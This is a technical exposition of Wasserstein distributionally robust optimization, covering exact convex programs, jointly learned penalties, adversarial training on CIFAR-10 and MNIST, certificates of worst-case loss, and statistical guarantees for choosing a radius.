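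These gains were measured on small networks against baselines from 2018. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* that DRO has brought limited practical improvement to this problem. They also cite a finding that ordinary training on features from a large pre-trained network outperforms most early methods. Their own system still includes a worst-case step, which alters the style of image features within a Wasserstein ball and trains the model to represent the original and altered versions similarly.

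## Training with a fixed radius

Some users know the size of the shift before they train, such as an engineer who has measured how far a sensor drifts. They want the best model for that shift, but with a fixed penalty γ they learn the achieved radius only after training. For some simple models, the constrained problem reduces to a convex program that a standard solver can solve exactly. For neural networks, the usual approach is to learn γ together with the model.

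### Exact programs for convex losses

Let the transport cost be plain distance, $c(z,z_0)=\|z-z_0\|$, and suppose that the loss is convex in the data and that the data can take any value in $\mathbb{R}^d$. Write $\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$ for the steepest slope of the loss as the data changes. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed in 2018 that the worst-case loss is then

$$\sup_{P:\ W_c(P,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(\theta;Z)] + \rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$$

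The reason is the same as for the linear loss earlier. The robust surrogate equals the ordinary loss when γ is at least $\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$. It is infinite when γ is smaller, because a convex loss has a direction in which its slope eventually exceeds γ and stays above it. The best γ is therefore $\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$, and the bound that Kuhn and colleagues give for losses with limited slopes is exact for convex losses.

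In *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018) point out that the worst case here is degenerate. The adversary either moves a vanishingly small mass towards infinity or moves nothing. Training therefore adds a penalty on the model's weights and produces no altered examples to inspect.

Logistic regression shows what the program looks like. Let labels be −1 or 1 and let the loss be $\log(1+e^{-y\beta^\top x})$. Its steepest slope is the dual norm $\|\beta\|_*$, which is the Euclidean length of β if distance is Euclidean, and the sum of its absolute values if distance is the largest change to any feature. With fixed labels, training solves

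$$\min_\beta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\beta^\top x_i}\right) + \rho\,\|\beta\|_*$$

Ordinary logistic regression has no solution on the three-point threshold data, because a threshold separates the points perfectly and a steeper curve therefore always lowers the loss. Training with a fixed radius of ρ = 0.1 and the threshold held at 2.5 gives a slope of 1.59.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who introduced distributionally robust logistic regression in 2015, also let the adversary flip labels. If a flip costs $a$, the two identities give

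$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\beta,\gamma,s}\quad & \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\beta^\top x_i}\right)\le s_i\\ & \log\left(1+e^{y_i\beta^\top x_i}\right)-\gamma a\le s_i\\ & \|\beta\|_*\le\gamma\end{aligned}$$

For every example, the first two constraints make $s_i$ at least as large as both the loss with the true label and the loss with the flipped label minus the penalty for flipping. The last constraint keeps the surrogate finite. With $d$ features, the program has $d+n+1$ variables and $2n+1$ convex constraints. Flipping a label raises the loss by exactly $y_i\beta^\top x_i$. When $\gamma=\|\beta\|_*$, the adversary therefore gains by flipping the label of any correctly classified example further than $a$ from the decision boundary, and these are the examples on which the model is most confident.

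The absolute error and the hinge loss of support vector machines also meet the conditions. Squared error grows too fast for plain distance, but with squared distance it has the closed form derived earlier for least squares. Deep networks do not meet the conditions because their loss is neither convex nor concave in the features. For them $\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$ is still an upper bound, but it can be very loose, and the steepest slope of a deep network is hard to compute.

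### A network that fits, and a second ball

A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs is linear in its inputs as long as no unit switches on or off. Pilanci and Ergen used this in 2020 to make training convex. They list the on-off patterns that the training examples can produce, give each pattern its own linear weights, and constrain those weights to agree with the pattern. If the network is wide enough, the convex problem has the same minimum loss as the original one. The list can be very long, so in practice users sample patterns at random.

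Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, show that with absolute error this convex problem is a linear regression on expanded features, which contain a copy of the input for each pattern that applies to it. The exact formula then gives the worst-case loss as the average error plus ρ times the dual norm of the weights. However, ρ now limits movement in the expanded features, where the adversary can change one copy of an input without changing the others. No change to the original input could do this, so ρ does not translate directly into a shift of the original data.

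Their program also has constraints that limit which models can be chosen, separate from the cap ρ, which limits the distributions available to the adversary. These include the pattern constraints and, for predicting the hourly energy use of buildings in Montréal, a rule that forecasts cannot be negative. The rule greatly reduced the number of negative forecasts in testing without a significant loss of accuracy.

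*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) restricts the adversary to distributions that lie in more than one ball. Adding a second ball, for instance one centred on another data set, cannot raise the worst-case loss. Each ball has its own radius and so its own penalty. The adversary's problem no longer splits into one search per example, because the total penalty for moving to a given point depends on an example from each data set. With 1,000 examples in each, there are a million pairs to consider.

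### Learning the penalty with the model

For other models, the duality identity turns constrained training into

$$\min_{\theta,\ \gamma\ge0}\ \left\{\gamma\rho+S_\theta(\gamma)\right\}$$

Since the problem minimises over both variables, training can update them together. The derivative in γ is ρ minus the achieved radius. After perturbing an example $z_t$ to $\hat z_t$, the update with step size η is

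$$\gamma_{t+1}=\max\left\{0,\ \gamma_t-\eta\left(\rho-c(\hat z_t,z_t)\right)\right\}$$

If the adversary has just spent more than ρ, its price rises, and if it has spent less, the price falls.

The regression example with $x=1$ and $y=2$ shows the first few rounds. Training starts at β = 0.5 and γ = 2, as before, but now has a target radius of ρ = 0.04. The step sizes are 0.1 for β and 10 for γ.

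| Round | β | γ | Distance moved | Transport cost | Penalty that matches ρ at this β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.43 | 0.184 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3.44 | 0.31 | 0.094 | 5.02 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 3.98 | 0.31 | 0.098 | 5.78 |

In the first round, the adversary exceeds the radius by 0.144, so γ rises by 1.44. In the third, it moves the data slightly further than in the second despite the higher γ, because the model has become steeper. The third update brings γ to 4.57, but by then the value that matches the radius is 6.15. Blanchet and colleagues suggest taking larger steps in γ than in the model's parameters, so that γ has nearly settled each time the model changes.

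In the same example, the constrained solution is β = 2, which fits the example exactly. Its matching penalty is γ = β² = 4, the edge of the region where the surrogate is finite. At this edge, every move by the adversary has the same penalised value, so the distance returned by the search is arbitrary and can't be used to decide how to change γ. A step in β can also make the loss infinite even if γ stays fixed. For example, γ = 4.3 gives a finite loss at β = 2 but an infinite loss at β = 2.1, where the limit is 4.41.

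When γ is too low, a network's loss may stay finite, but the search for the worst point can fail, and the update can then push γ even lower. In the smooth threshold example at γ = 0.4, gradient ascent stopped at a move with a transport cost of 0.029, while the best move had a cost of about 1.32. With ρ = 0.1, the update lowers γ because the measured cost is below ρ, but the true cost is far above ρ, so γ should rise sharply. A lower bound on γ prevents this, but for a network the safe bound depends on the current parameters.

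Small batches also make the updates to γ noisy, because all examples share one penalty and a batch can miss the few with the largest transport costs. In the earlier model, the slope is 1 at 990 examples and 30 at the other ten. At γ = 10, the transport cost is 0.0025 for each ordinary example and 2.25 for each fragile one, or 0.025 on average. If ρ = 0.01, this average is too high and γ should rise. But about 35% of random batches of 100 contain no fragile example, and each of those batches lowers γ. The estimates are right on average, so a small step size or a running average helps, though γ then responds more slowly when the model changes. Bai and colleagues avoid these noisy updates by estimating the matching penalty from a sample of the training set.

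### When a small radius makes training easier

Blanchet and colleagues prove that joint training can work well for linear models. They assume a convex loss that depends on the features only through $\beta^\top x$, has bounded second derivatives and grows no faster than quadratically. The transport cost is a squared distance that may weight directions differently at different data points. The coefficients $\beta$ must lie in a bounded set.

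Suppose also that the loss curves upwards, and that its slope and $\beta^\top x$ are both non-negligible for a fixed share of the data. Then the joint objective is strongly convex near its minimum for every radius below a limit that does not depend on the number of examples. The error of stochastic gradient descent with averaged iterates then falls as $1/k$ after $k$ steps, instead of $1/\sqrt k$.

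Ordinary least squares training with more features than examples has many perfect fits, and its objective is flat between them. The adversary adds curvature that singles out one solution, so robust training can need fewer steps. Each step also requires finding the worst perturbation, but for a linear model this is a one-dimensional search that bisection solves quickly.

The result depends on rescaling the penalty. As ρ shrinks, the matching γ grows like $1/\sqrt\rho$, so Blanchet and colleagues train the variable $\gamma\sqrt\rho$, which stays bounded. The guaranteed curvature is then proportional to √ρ instead of ρ. At ρ = 0.0001, this makes it 0.01 instead of 0.0001, up to constants. After each step, they move the variables back into a region where γ is safely above the level at which the surrogate becomes infinite. They suggest the same rescaling may help with the networks that Sinha and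 colleagues trained, although their theorems do not cover networks.

γ can also be found by a one-dimensional search instead of gradient steps. For each candidate γ, the search trains the model to completion with the penalty fixed at that value, then adds γρ to the penalised loss. This total is convex in γ for these models, so the search finds the best value.

### Learned penalties in deep adversarial training

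In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) applied the γ update to deep networks. Their cost equals the largest pixel change up to ε and rises more steeply beyond it, about 64 times as fast with their recommended setting and CIFAR-10 step size. They also set the radius to ε, so their budget is an average distance, not an average squared distance. If the cost beyond ε were infinite, every permitted attack would fit the budget, the best γ would be zero and the method would reduce to pointwise training. A steep but finite cost lets some images go slightly past ε.

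For each batch, the algorithm perturbs the images by gradient ascent at the current γ, updates γ from the average cost, and then updates the network. It never clips a perturbation back to ε. Bui and colleagues added this procedure to the projected-gradient method of Madry and colleagues, to TRADES, and to MART, which gives more weight to images the network classifies with low confidence. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for the pointwise version first and the learned penalty second. Both attacks are pointwise with a limit of 8/255.

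| Method | Unaltered images | Projected-gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | 86.4 → 86.4 | 46.0 → 48.9 | 42.5 → 44.8 |
| TRADES | 80.8 → 84.4 | 51.9 → 53.6 | 49.1 → 49.9 |
| MART | 81.9 → 80.1 | 53.3 → 54.1 | 48.2 → 49.1 |

The AutoAttack scores come from 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the smaller gains in that column could be noise. On a larger network and all 10,000 test images, three methods gained between 0.5 and 0.9 points.

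On MNIST, the differences were far larger once the attack exceeded the training limit. Networks trained at 0.3 and attacked at 0.375 kept 0.9% to 6.8% accuracy with pointwise training and 79% to 95% with the learned penalty.

The adversary with a learned penalty makes larger changes, which alone might explain the gains. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, its average largest pixel change was 0.034, against 0.031 for the pointwise adversary. Bui and colleagues therefore retrained the pointwise network with limits of 0.034 and 0.037. Averaged over six attack strengths, its accuracy rose by 0.75 points at 0.034 and fell by 0.07 points at 0.037, while the learned penalty raised accuracy by 3.08 points. A uniformly larger limit thus does not reproduce the effect on CIFAR-10. The check does not rule out this explanation for MNIST, where the gains are largest.

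The same measurement shows that training did not enforce the radius. The smoothed cost is never below the distance, so an average distance of 0.034 means the average cost exceeded the budget of 0.031. The learned γ was still too low to keep the adversary within its budget. The results are therefore stronger evidence for this training procedure than for solving the constrained problem at the stated radius.

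Bui and colleagues also tried WRM, which uses a fixed penalty, and report that it did not reach reasonable accuracy. Their method changes the cost as well as learning γ, so training a network with their cost and a fixed γ would better test what learning the penalty contributes.

### Replacing the worst point with weighted samples

Entropic smoothing avoids the search for a worst point. It draws random points around each example and gives more weight to those with a high loss after payment. With squared distance as the cost, points drawn from a normal distribution of variance σ² in each direction, and a temperature τ > 0, the smoothed surrogate is

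$$\phi_{\gamma,\tau}(\theta;z_0)=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(z_0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

At a low temperature, the largest exponential dominates the average, so the value approaches the true maximum. Wang, Gao and Xie developed the idea as Sinkhorn DRO, named after an algorithm for transport problems with an entropy term. They include this term in the distance between distributions, which spreads the adversary's mass over a neighbourhood instead of concentrating it on single points.

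The gradients also use weighted averages, in which each sampled point's weight is proportional to its exponential. The gradient in θ is the weighted average of the loss gradients at those points, and the derivative in γ is ρ minus the weighted average of their costs. The method does not require concavity, so there is no threshold for γ below which the method fails.

For the smooth threshold example at γ = 0.4, the true surrogate is 0.117, and gradient ascent found only 0.023. With σ = 1, the smoothed surrogate takes these values:

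| Temperature τ | Smoothed surrogate |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.084 |
| 0.001 | 0.112 |

When the temperature τ is low, sampling finds the attack that ascent missed across the threshold, but at τ = 0.05 its estimate is no better than ascent's. The smoothed value never exceeds the true maximum, so adding γρ no longer guarantees an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Lowering τ reduces this bias but wastes samples. At τ = 0.001, only about 2% of draws land within 0.05 of the peak, and the rest carry little weight. The weighted averages are also biased when the number of draws is finite, but this bias disappears as the number grows.

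High dimensions make sampling much harder. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) gives an upper bound on the variance of the sampled gradients. With squared distance and $2\gamma\sigma^2=\tau$, the bound contains the factor $(4/3)^{d/2}$, which is about 1.8 million in 100 dimensions. The real variance may be far smaller.

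Their convergence proof also requires ρ to exceed $d\sigma^2$, the average squared distance from an example to its random samples. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 pixel values, so a Euclidean radius of √ρ = 1/2 would require σ to stay below 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. The random samples would then cover only small changes to each pixel.

### Smoothing with constraints on the decision

Villuendas and colleagues use smoothing for problems in which the decision must satisfy complicated constraints. For example, traffic flows must meet the demand between every pair of places. These constraints limit θ, while ρ separately limits the adversary. An ordinary gradient step could violate the constraints on θ, and finding the nearest permitted decision can take a lot of computation.

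The Frank–Wolfe method only requires minimising a linear function over that set. At each step it replaces the objective with its linear approximation, finds the permitted decision that minimises it, and moves part of the way there. For traffic this means finding shortest paths, and for spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network without loops, finding the tree with the lowest total weight. Villuendas and colleagues apply the step to the decision and γ together, and average each noisy gradient with earlier ones. For convex losses, they prove that the expected error after $t$ steps falls at least as fast as $t^{-1/3}$, so halving the error bound takes eight times as many steps.

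The method requires an upper limit on γ. The proof gives one, but a very large γ makes the exponential weights numerically unstable, so the limit used in experiments comes from a sampling rule of thumb. If γ finishes at that limit, the smoothed adversary may still exceed the radius ρ, and a user should check for this.

The method was tested on a road network with 24 junctions and 76 links, using 100 random draws for each of ten scenarios per step. On test scenarios from a deliberately shifted distribution, the average travel-time objective was 1.04 million for the robust solution and 1.92 million for ordinary training. Ordinary training did better on the original data. The comparison is evidence that the method is robust to that shift, but it provides little evidence on whether a radius is better than a penalty, because it doesn't include a fixed-penalty solution.

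Sampling can also take a lot of memory. In one experiment on a spanning-tree problem with 50 points and 350 possible links, ten draws for each of 100 training scenarios would have required storing about 122 million numbers per step, so training used small batches instead.

### Tuning, computation and checks

The table compares gradient-based training at a fixed radius with training at a fixed penalty.

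| | Fixed radius ρ | Fixed penalty γ |
|---|---|---|
| Tune | ρ, the starting γ, its step size and its floor | γ |
| Compute at each step | One perturbation per example and the average transport cost | One perturbation per example |
| Reach a target radius | One run, if γ settles | Usually several full runs |
| Check afterwards | Whether γ has settled and the adversary spends ρ on the full training set | What radius the adversary achieves on the full training set |

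Updating γ adds almost no computation, because the search for perturbations already produces the transport costs, but keeping γ stable is harder. Under either formulation, the user must also check that the inner search finds the worst points. This is easier with a fixed penalty, because the user can choose a γ at the start that is well above the values for which the search is unreliable, whereas a prescribed radius may require one of those values.

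After training, the user can hold θ fixed and minimise $\gamma\rho+S_\theta(\gamma)$ over γ. This is a convex problem in one variable for any model, and its minimum is the worst-case loss at the desired radius ρ, provided the inner search is accurate.

That calculation matters most when someone tries several penalties until the achieved radius is right. With the regression models A and B from earlier, fixed-penalty training achieves the target radius ρ = 0.1 at two penalties, returning B at γ = 8.47 and A at γ = 4.16. A user who starts with a large penalty and lowers it would stop at B, whose worst-case loss of 1.79 is higher than A's 1.73. Exact joint minimisation would choose A, but gradient training of a network can also stop at the worse of two such solutions, so it is worth comparing the worst-case losses of several runs at the same ρ.

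## Certificates, and how to choose a radius or a penalty

The worst-case loss computed after training covers perturbations of the training examples, but a guarantee must also cover data from outside the sample. Sinha and colleagues derive such a guarantee, an upper bound called a certificate, from the duality between the constraint and penalty formulations. It applies to any model, whether training used a radius, a penalty or neither. But it bounds only the average loss, and its allowance for sampling error is so large that the bound is not useful for most deep networks.

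### One line above the worst-case curve

Let $P_0$ be the population distribution from which the training examples come, and suppose the loss is bounded. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of the sample, the following holds for every model θ, every radius ρ and every penalty γ at once:

$$\sup_{P:\ W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+S_\theta(\gamma)+e_n(t)$$

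The first two terms on the right form the dual upper bound on the sample's worst-case loss. The third, $e_n(t)$, allows for the difference between the sample and the population. The statement covers all models at once, so it applies to the trained model even though that model depends on the sample.

For a fixed γ, the first two terms form a line in ρ with slope γ. The exact worst-case loss on the sample is a concave curve that lies on or below this line and touches it at the achieved radius. The table compares the line and the curve for regression model A from the earlier sections at γ = 6, where the line is 1.2 + 6ρ and the curve is $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2$.

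| Radius ρ | Certificate without sampling error | Exact worst-case loss on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.09 | 1.74 | 1.69 |
| 0.25 | 2.70 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 7.20 | 4.00 |

The bound is exact at the achieved radius of 0.04, nearly exact close to it, and loose at a radius of 1. Minimising the bound over γ tightens it without retraining. At ρ = 1, setting γ = 2 lowers the certificate to 4.00.

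Sinha and colleagues plotted the line for their networks on the synthetic data and on MNIST, next to the worst-case loss on test data. They obtained the test curve by attacking the test set at a series of penalties and recording the radius and loss each time. The line stayed above the curve and, on the synthetic data, almost touched it near the achieved radius. The plots leave out $e_n$, so they support the dual bound as an estimate of test performance but don't show how large the full certificate would be.

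### When the search stops too early

The inequality holds for every γ, including values at which the inner problem is not concave. However, gradient ascent may stop below the maximum and so underestimate $S_\theta(\gamma)$.

For the smooth threshold classifier with its single example at −1, for instance, ascent at γ = 0.4 returned a surrogate of 0.023, where the true value was 0.117. The computed certificate for a radius of 0.5 is then 0.2 + 0.023 = 0.223. This is not a valid upper bound, because an adversary who moves 38% of the mass to 0.15 stays within that radius and produces an average loss of 0.255. The correct certificate is 0.317.

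If the inner objective is strongly concave with constant $\mu$, a user can correct for stopping the maximisation early. When the gradient at the stopping point has length $g$, the maximum is at most $g^2/(2\mu)$ above the value reached, so adding this amount to the computed surrogate restores a valid bound. With $g$ = 0.01 and $\mu$ = 0.5, the correction is 0.0001. But the objective must be strongly concave with this $\mu$ everywhere the adversary might move the input, and Sinha and colleagues checked second derivatives at the training points, which does not establish this.

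### The price of covering every model

The sampling term $e_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with the variety of models under consideration. Sinha and colleagues measure this variety with covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of reference models needed for every model to have a reference model whose loss is within a given tolerance of its own at every possible data point.

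Covering a class of models to a given accuracy takes about as many models with the adversary as without it. If two models' losses differ by at most 0.01 everywhere, their surrogates at the same γ also differ by at most 0.01, because both surrogates maximise over the same points and subtract the same transport penalty at each point.

Ordinary covering numbers are already very large for deep networks. For a model with $d$ parameters, the leading part of $e_n$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. With a million parameters and 60,000 training images, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 4.1 before constants, which is more than the maximum of a loss between 0 and 1. Sinha and colleagues concede that such bounds may be too large for security-critical use. They suggest replacing covering numbers with finer measures, such as bounds based on classification margins.

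A companion theorem compares the achieved radius, which is the average transport cost that the penalised adversary incurs on the sample, with the average it would incur on the population at the same γ. The two averages differ by an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, for all models at once, if the data lie in a bounded region, the cost varies smoothly and γ is large enough for strong concavity. Under these conditions each example's worst point moves smoothly as θ changes. Models with similar parameters therefore have similar achieved radii, so the proof only needs to check a finite set of models.

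The regression formula $\hat\rho=b^2\,\mathrm{MSE}/(\gamma-b^2)^2$ illustrates the result. If model A's mean squared error is 1 on the training sample and 1.1 on new data, its achieved radius at γ = 6 rises from 0.04 to 0.044. At γ = 1.5, much closer to the point where the surrogate becomes infinite, the same difference in error raises the radius from 4 to 4.4. The theorem therefore supports quoting a radius measured on training data when γ is well above that point and the sample is large relative to the number of parameters.

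### Computing the bound on test data

The dual bound holds for any distribution, so a user can put the test set in place of the training set. Take $m$ test examples $z_1,\dots,z_m$, and write $V^{\text{test}}_\theta(\rho)$ for the worst-case loss within radius ρ of their empirical distribution. Then for every γ and ρ,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ \sup_{z:\ c(z,z_i)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;z)\ \le\ V^{\text{test}}_\theta(\rho)\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)$$

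The statement has no sampling term because it concerns perturbations of these particular examples. The left side is the average loss under a pointwise attack, so one calculation covers both a pointwise cap and an average budget in the same norm.

The correction for going from the test set to the population is much smaller than it was with training data. The user fixes the model and γ before looking at the test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality only has to be applied to one average. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 test examples, adding 0.012 to the right side gives a bound on the population's worst-case loss with 95% confidence, however many parameters the network has. Trying ten values of γ and keeping the best raises the correction to 0.016. The inner maximisation is the remaining difficulty.

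A bound on average loss permits a few inputs to fail badly. For a single input, the definition of the surrogate gives a separate bound:

$$\ell(\theta;z)\ \le\ \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)+\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\qquad\text{for every } z$$

With cross-entropy loss, a classifier can make a mistake only if it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, which means the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose γ = 0.37, as in the MNIST experiment, and an image has a surrogate of 0.3. Then any image within Euclidean distance 1 that has the same label has a loss of at most 0.3 + 0.37 = 0.67, so the network classifies it correctly. If the true label is unknown, the user can compute the surrogate with the predicted label instead and learn whether a small change could alter the prediction, but not whether the prediction is right.

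The same threshold turns a bound on average cross-entropy into a bound on error. Each mistake adds at least 0.693 to the loss, so a certified worst-case loss of 0.2 means that at most 29% of the probability mass can be misclassified under any distribution within the radius. The true figure may be far lower, since correctly classified examples also contribute to the loss.

### Attacks that bound the error from below

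Any distribution inside the ball gives a lower bound on the worst case. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, build such distributions to maximise the share of misclassified examples. They call the method a Wasserstein distributional attack.

It has two stages. The search stage takes each correctly classified image and follows several paths, each of which raises the score of one rival class relative to the true class. When a path reaches a misclassified image, the search repeatedly halves the last step to find a misclassified point close to the decision boundary, then keeps the nearest point from all the paths. The allocation stage solves a linear program to decide how much of each image's probability to move under the shared budget. If each image has one candidate point, this amounts to choosing the misclassifications that use the least budget first,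 until the budget runs out.

Bai and colleagues' attack for the average budget sends each image to a single destination. Le and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), using one ResNet-18 network for each dataset. They measured distance as the largest pixel change, with √ρ = 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

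| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 84.59% | 65.45% | 52.92% |
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 55.54% | 27.68% | 25.26% |
| Average budget, Bai's attack | 46.71% | 14.52% | 15.26% |
| Average budget, Le's attack | 25.19% | 4.09% | 2.65% |

Splitting an image's probability between points explains almost none of the gain, because an optimal allocation needs to split at most one image. The attack succeeds by finding misclassified points closer to the original images and by leaving unchanged the images that would need large perturbations. Le and colleagues took the points that Bai's attack finds at the original budget and at four times that budget, added points refined by bisection, and reallocated the probability. This lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network from 46.71% to 31.42%. Their own search lowered it by another six percentage points.

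The new attack reduced average accuracy over ten CIFAR-10 networks to 29.5%. This confirms that earlier attacks with an average budget overstated robustness, and a better search could lower the accuracy further. No upper bound on the error is available to show how much lower it could go, because standard residual networks use ReLUs, for which the penalised search has no guarantee.

### A lower loss with more mistakes

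Cross-entropy is a stand-in for the error rate, but the worst-case values of the two can rank models differently. Le and colleagues prove that worst-case loss and worst-case error rank all models in the same order, for every empirical distribution and every positive radius, only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the usual margin losses fail this condition because they keep falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident.

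Worst-case cross-entropy can favour a classifier that is always wrong over one that is always right. Suppose there are ten classes, every example belongs to class 1, and two classifiers ignore their input. The first gives class 1 a probability of 0.2 and each other class 0.089, so it is always right, with a cross-entropy of 1.61. The second gives class 1 a probability of 0.49 and class 2 a probability of 0.51, so it is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. Moving the features changes neither output, so these are also the worst-case losses at any radius, and DRO with cross-entropy would select the second classifier. Le and colleagues prove that at every positive radius there are two models, one with zero worst-case error and the other with a worst-case error as close to 100% as desired, for which the first has the higher worst-case loss.

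Their theorem allows any classifier and any data, so it does not establish how often trained networks disagree in this way. They compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set and point to one of the eight that had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack. They also found individual images on which the network with the lower loss was wrong and the other was right, but they selected those images to show this. All these values come from attacks, not exact worst cases. The evidence is enough to show that the network with the smaller certificate cannot be assumed to be the more accurate one. The guarantee that each certificate gives through the log 2 threshold still holds.

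### Guarantees for the model that training returns

A certificate bounds one model's worst-case loss. Another kind of guarantee compares the trained model with the best model that unlimited data would have produced. Recent results give this second kind separately for the penalty and constraint formulations.

For the constraint, Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and β and training solves the constrained problem exactly on $n$ examples. Then, for any $a>0$, the model's worst-case loss on the population exceeds the lowest possible value by less than

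$$4D_n+a\qquad\text{with probability at least}\quad 1-e^{-na^2/(2\beta^2)}$$

$D_n$ measures the variety of the model class and, under suitable conditions, falls to zero as $n$ grows. With β = 1, $n$ = 50,000 and $a$ = 0.02, the probability of failure is about 0.00005, so the size of the bound depends almost entirely on $D_n$.

Birrell and Shen's result covers costs that earlier theorems left out, including the pointwise cap and softened versions of it, which are zero up to a set distance and positive beyond it. The proof must control the surrogate at every γ from zero to infinity. At very large γ, the surrogate nearly equals the highest loss within that distance, so only a finite range of penalties needs checking. The same step bounds the surrogate's sampling error at any single γ, so it would also work for a fixed penalty, although they state their theorems for the constraint.

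The bound does not grow as the radius shrinks. An earlier result for Wasserstein distances of order $p$ contained the factor $\rho^{-(p-1)}$, with ρ in units of distance, which made it useless at the small radii that adversarial training uses. Other earlier bounds did not approach zero as the amount of data grew. But $D_n$ again relies on covering numbers over all possible data points, so the obstacle that Sinha and colleagues described for deep networks remains. The theorems also assume a single limit on the slope of the loss for all permitted models.

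*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) proves central limit theorems for the lowest penalised risk that any classifier can reach on a sample of size n. The deviations of this risk from its own average, multiplied by √n, approach a normal distribution. The classifier can be any measurable function that assigns probabilities to classes, and the loss is one minus the probability of the true class. The transport costs covered include powers of distance, such as $(\text{distance}/\varepsilon)^2$ with a penalty of 1, which is the same as squared distance with γ = 1/ε².

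That average can differ from the population value, so the theorem alone does not give a confidence interval for the population risk. Kim and Kwon obtain a version centred on the population value by first adding random noise to the features. Both versions require the dual problem to have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes whose features have densities and connected supports, except when the adversary's best attack makes the classes coincide completely.

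Kim and Kwon exclude the pointwise cap, and one of their examples shows why. Three equally common classes sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the changes in the two coordinates, and the adversary may move each point by at most 1. It can send all three classes to (0, 0), where the best classifier can only guess and is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third class starts even slightly further left, the adversary can no longer make it overlap with the others, and the best achievable error drops from two thirds to one third. A transport cost that rises gradually with distance removes this jump.

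They also bound how far a classifier that is optimal on the sample falls short on the population. The bound is a multiple of a Wasserstein distance between sample and population. In $d$ feature dimensions, with $d$ at least 3, it shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many examples. It shrinks faster for data in a bounded region with a lower effective dimension. The slow rate comes from allowing every measurable classifier, and the theorems do not describe a particular neural network architecture.

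### Choosing a radius

The right radius ρ depends on its purpose. If the user fears a shift or an attack, ρ should match its size and stay fixed as data accumulate. If the user is only worried that the sample is small, ρ should shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

Paired measurements are the simplest way to estimate the size of a shift. Suppose an engineer records the same objects before and after a sensor drifts, and the average squared change in the features is 0.04. The pairing is a transport plan between the two sets of readings, and the optimal plan has a transport cost no higher than this, so ρ = 0.04 is large enough to include the drifted sample. If the transport cost forbids relabelling, this works only when each object keeps the same label.

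An early rule for handling sampling error was to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recounts that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derived a distance radius of order $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$ in this way, where $d$ is now the dimension of the data. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at that rate the radius for 60,000 images is only 1.4% smaller than the radius for a single image.

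The rule gives a larger radius than necessary because it protects against every possible loss function, when the user cares only about the losses of the models being considered. Blanchet and co-workers require only that the ball contain at least one distribution that shares an optimal model with the true distribution. This permits a distance radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, but their argument holds only in the limit of large samples with the dimension fixed.

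Gao proves that the $1/\sqrt n$ rate also works at finite sample sizes, for Wasserstein distances of order 1 to 2. Under conditions on the data and the model class, every model's true loss is, with high probability, at most its worst-case loss on the sample plus a remainder of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. As shown earlier, when the cost is squared distance, a small ball raises a model's loss by about $\sqrt\rho$ times its root-mean-square gradient. Gao shows that the sampling error of the average loss is at most a multiple of that gradient divided by $\sqrt n$. A ball can therefore compensate for the sampling error even when it is too small to contain the true distribution.

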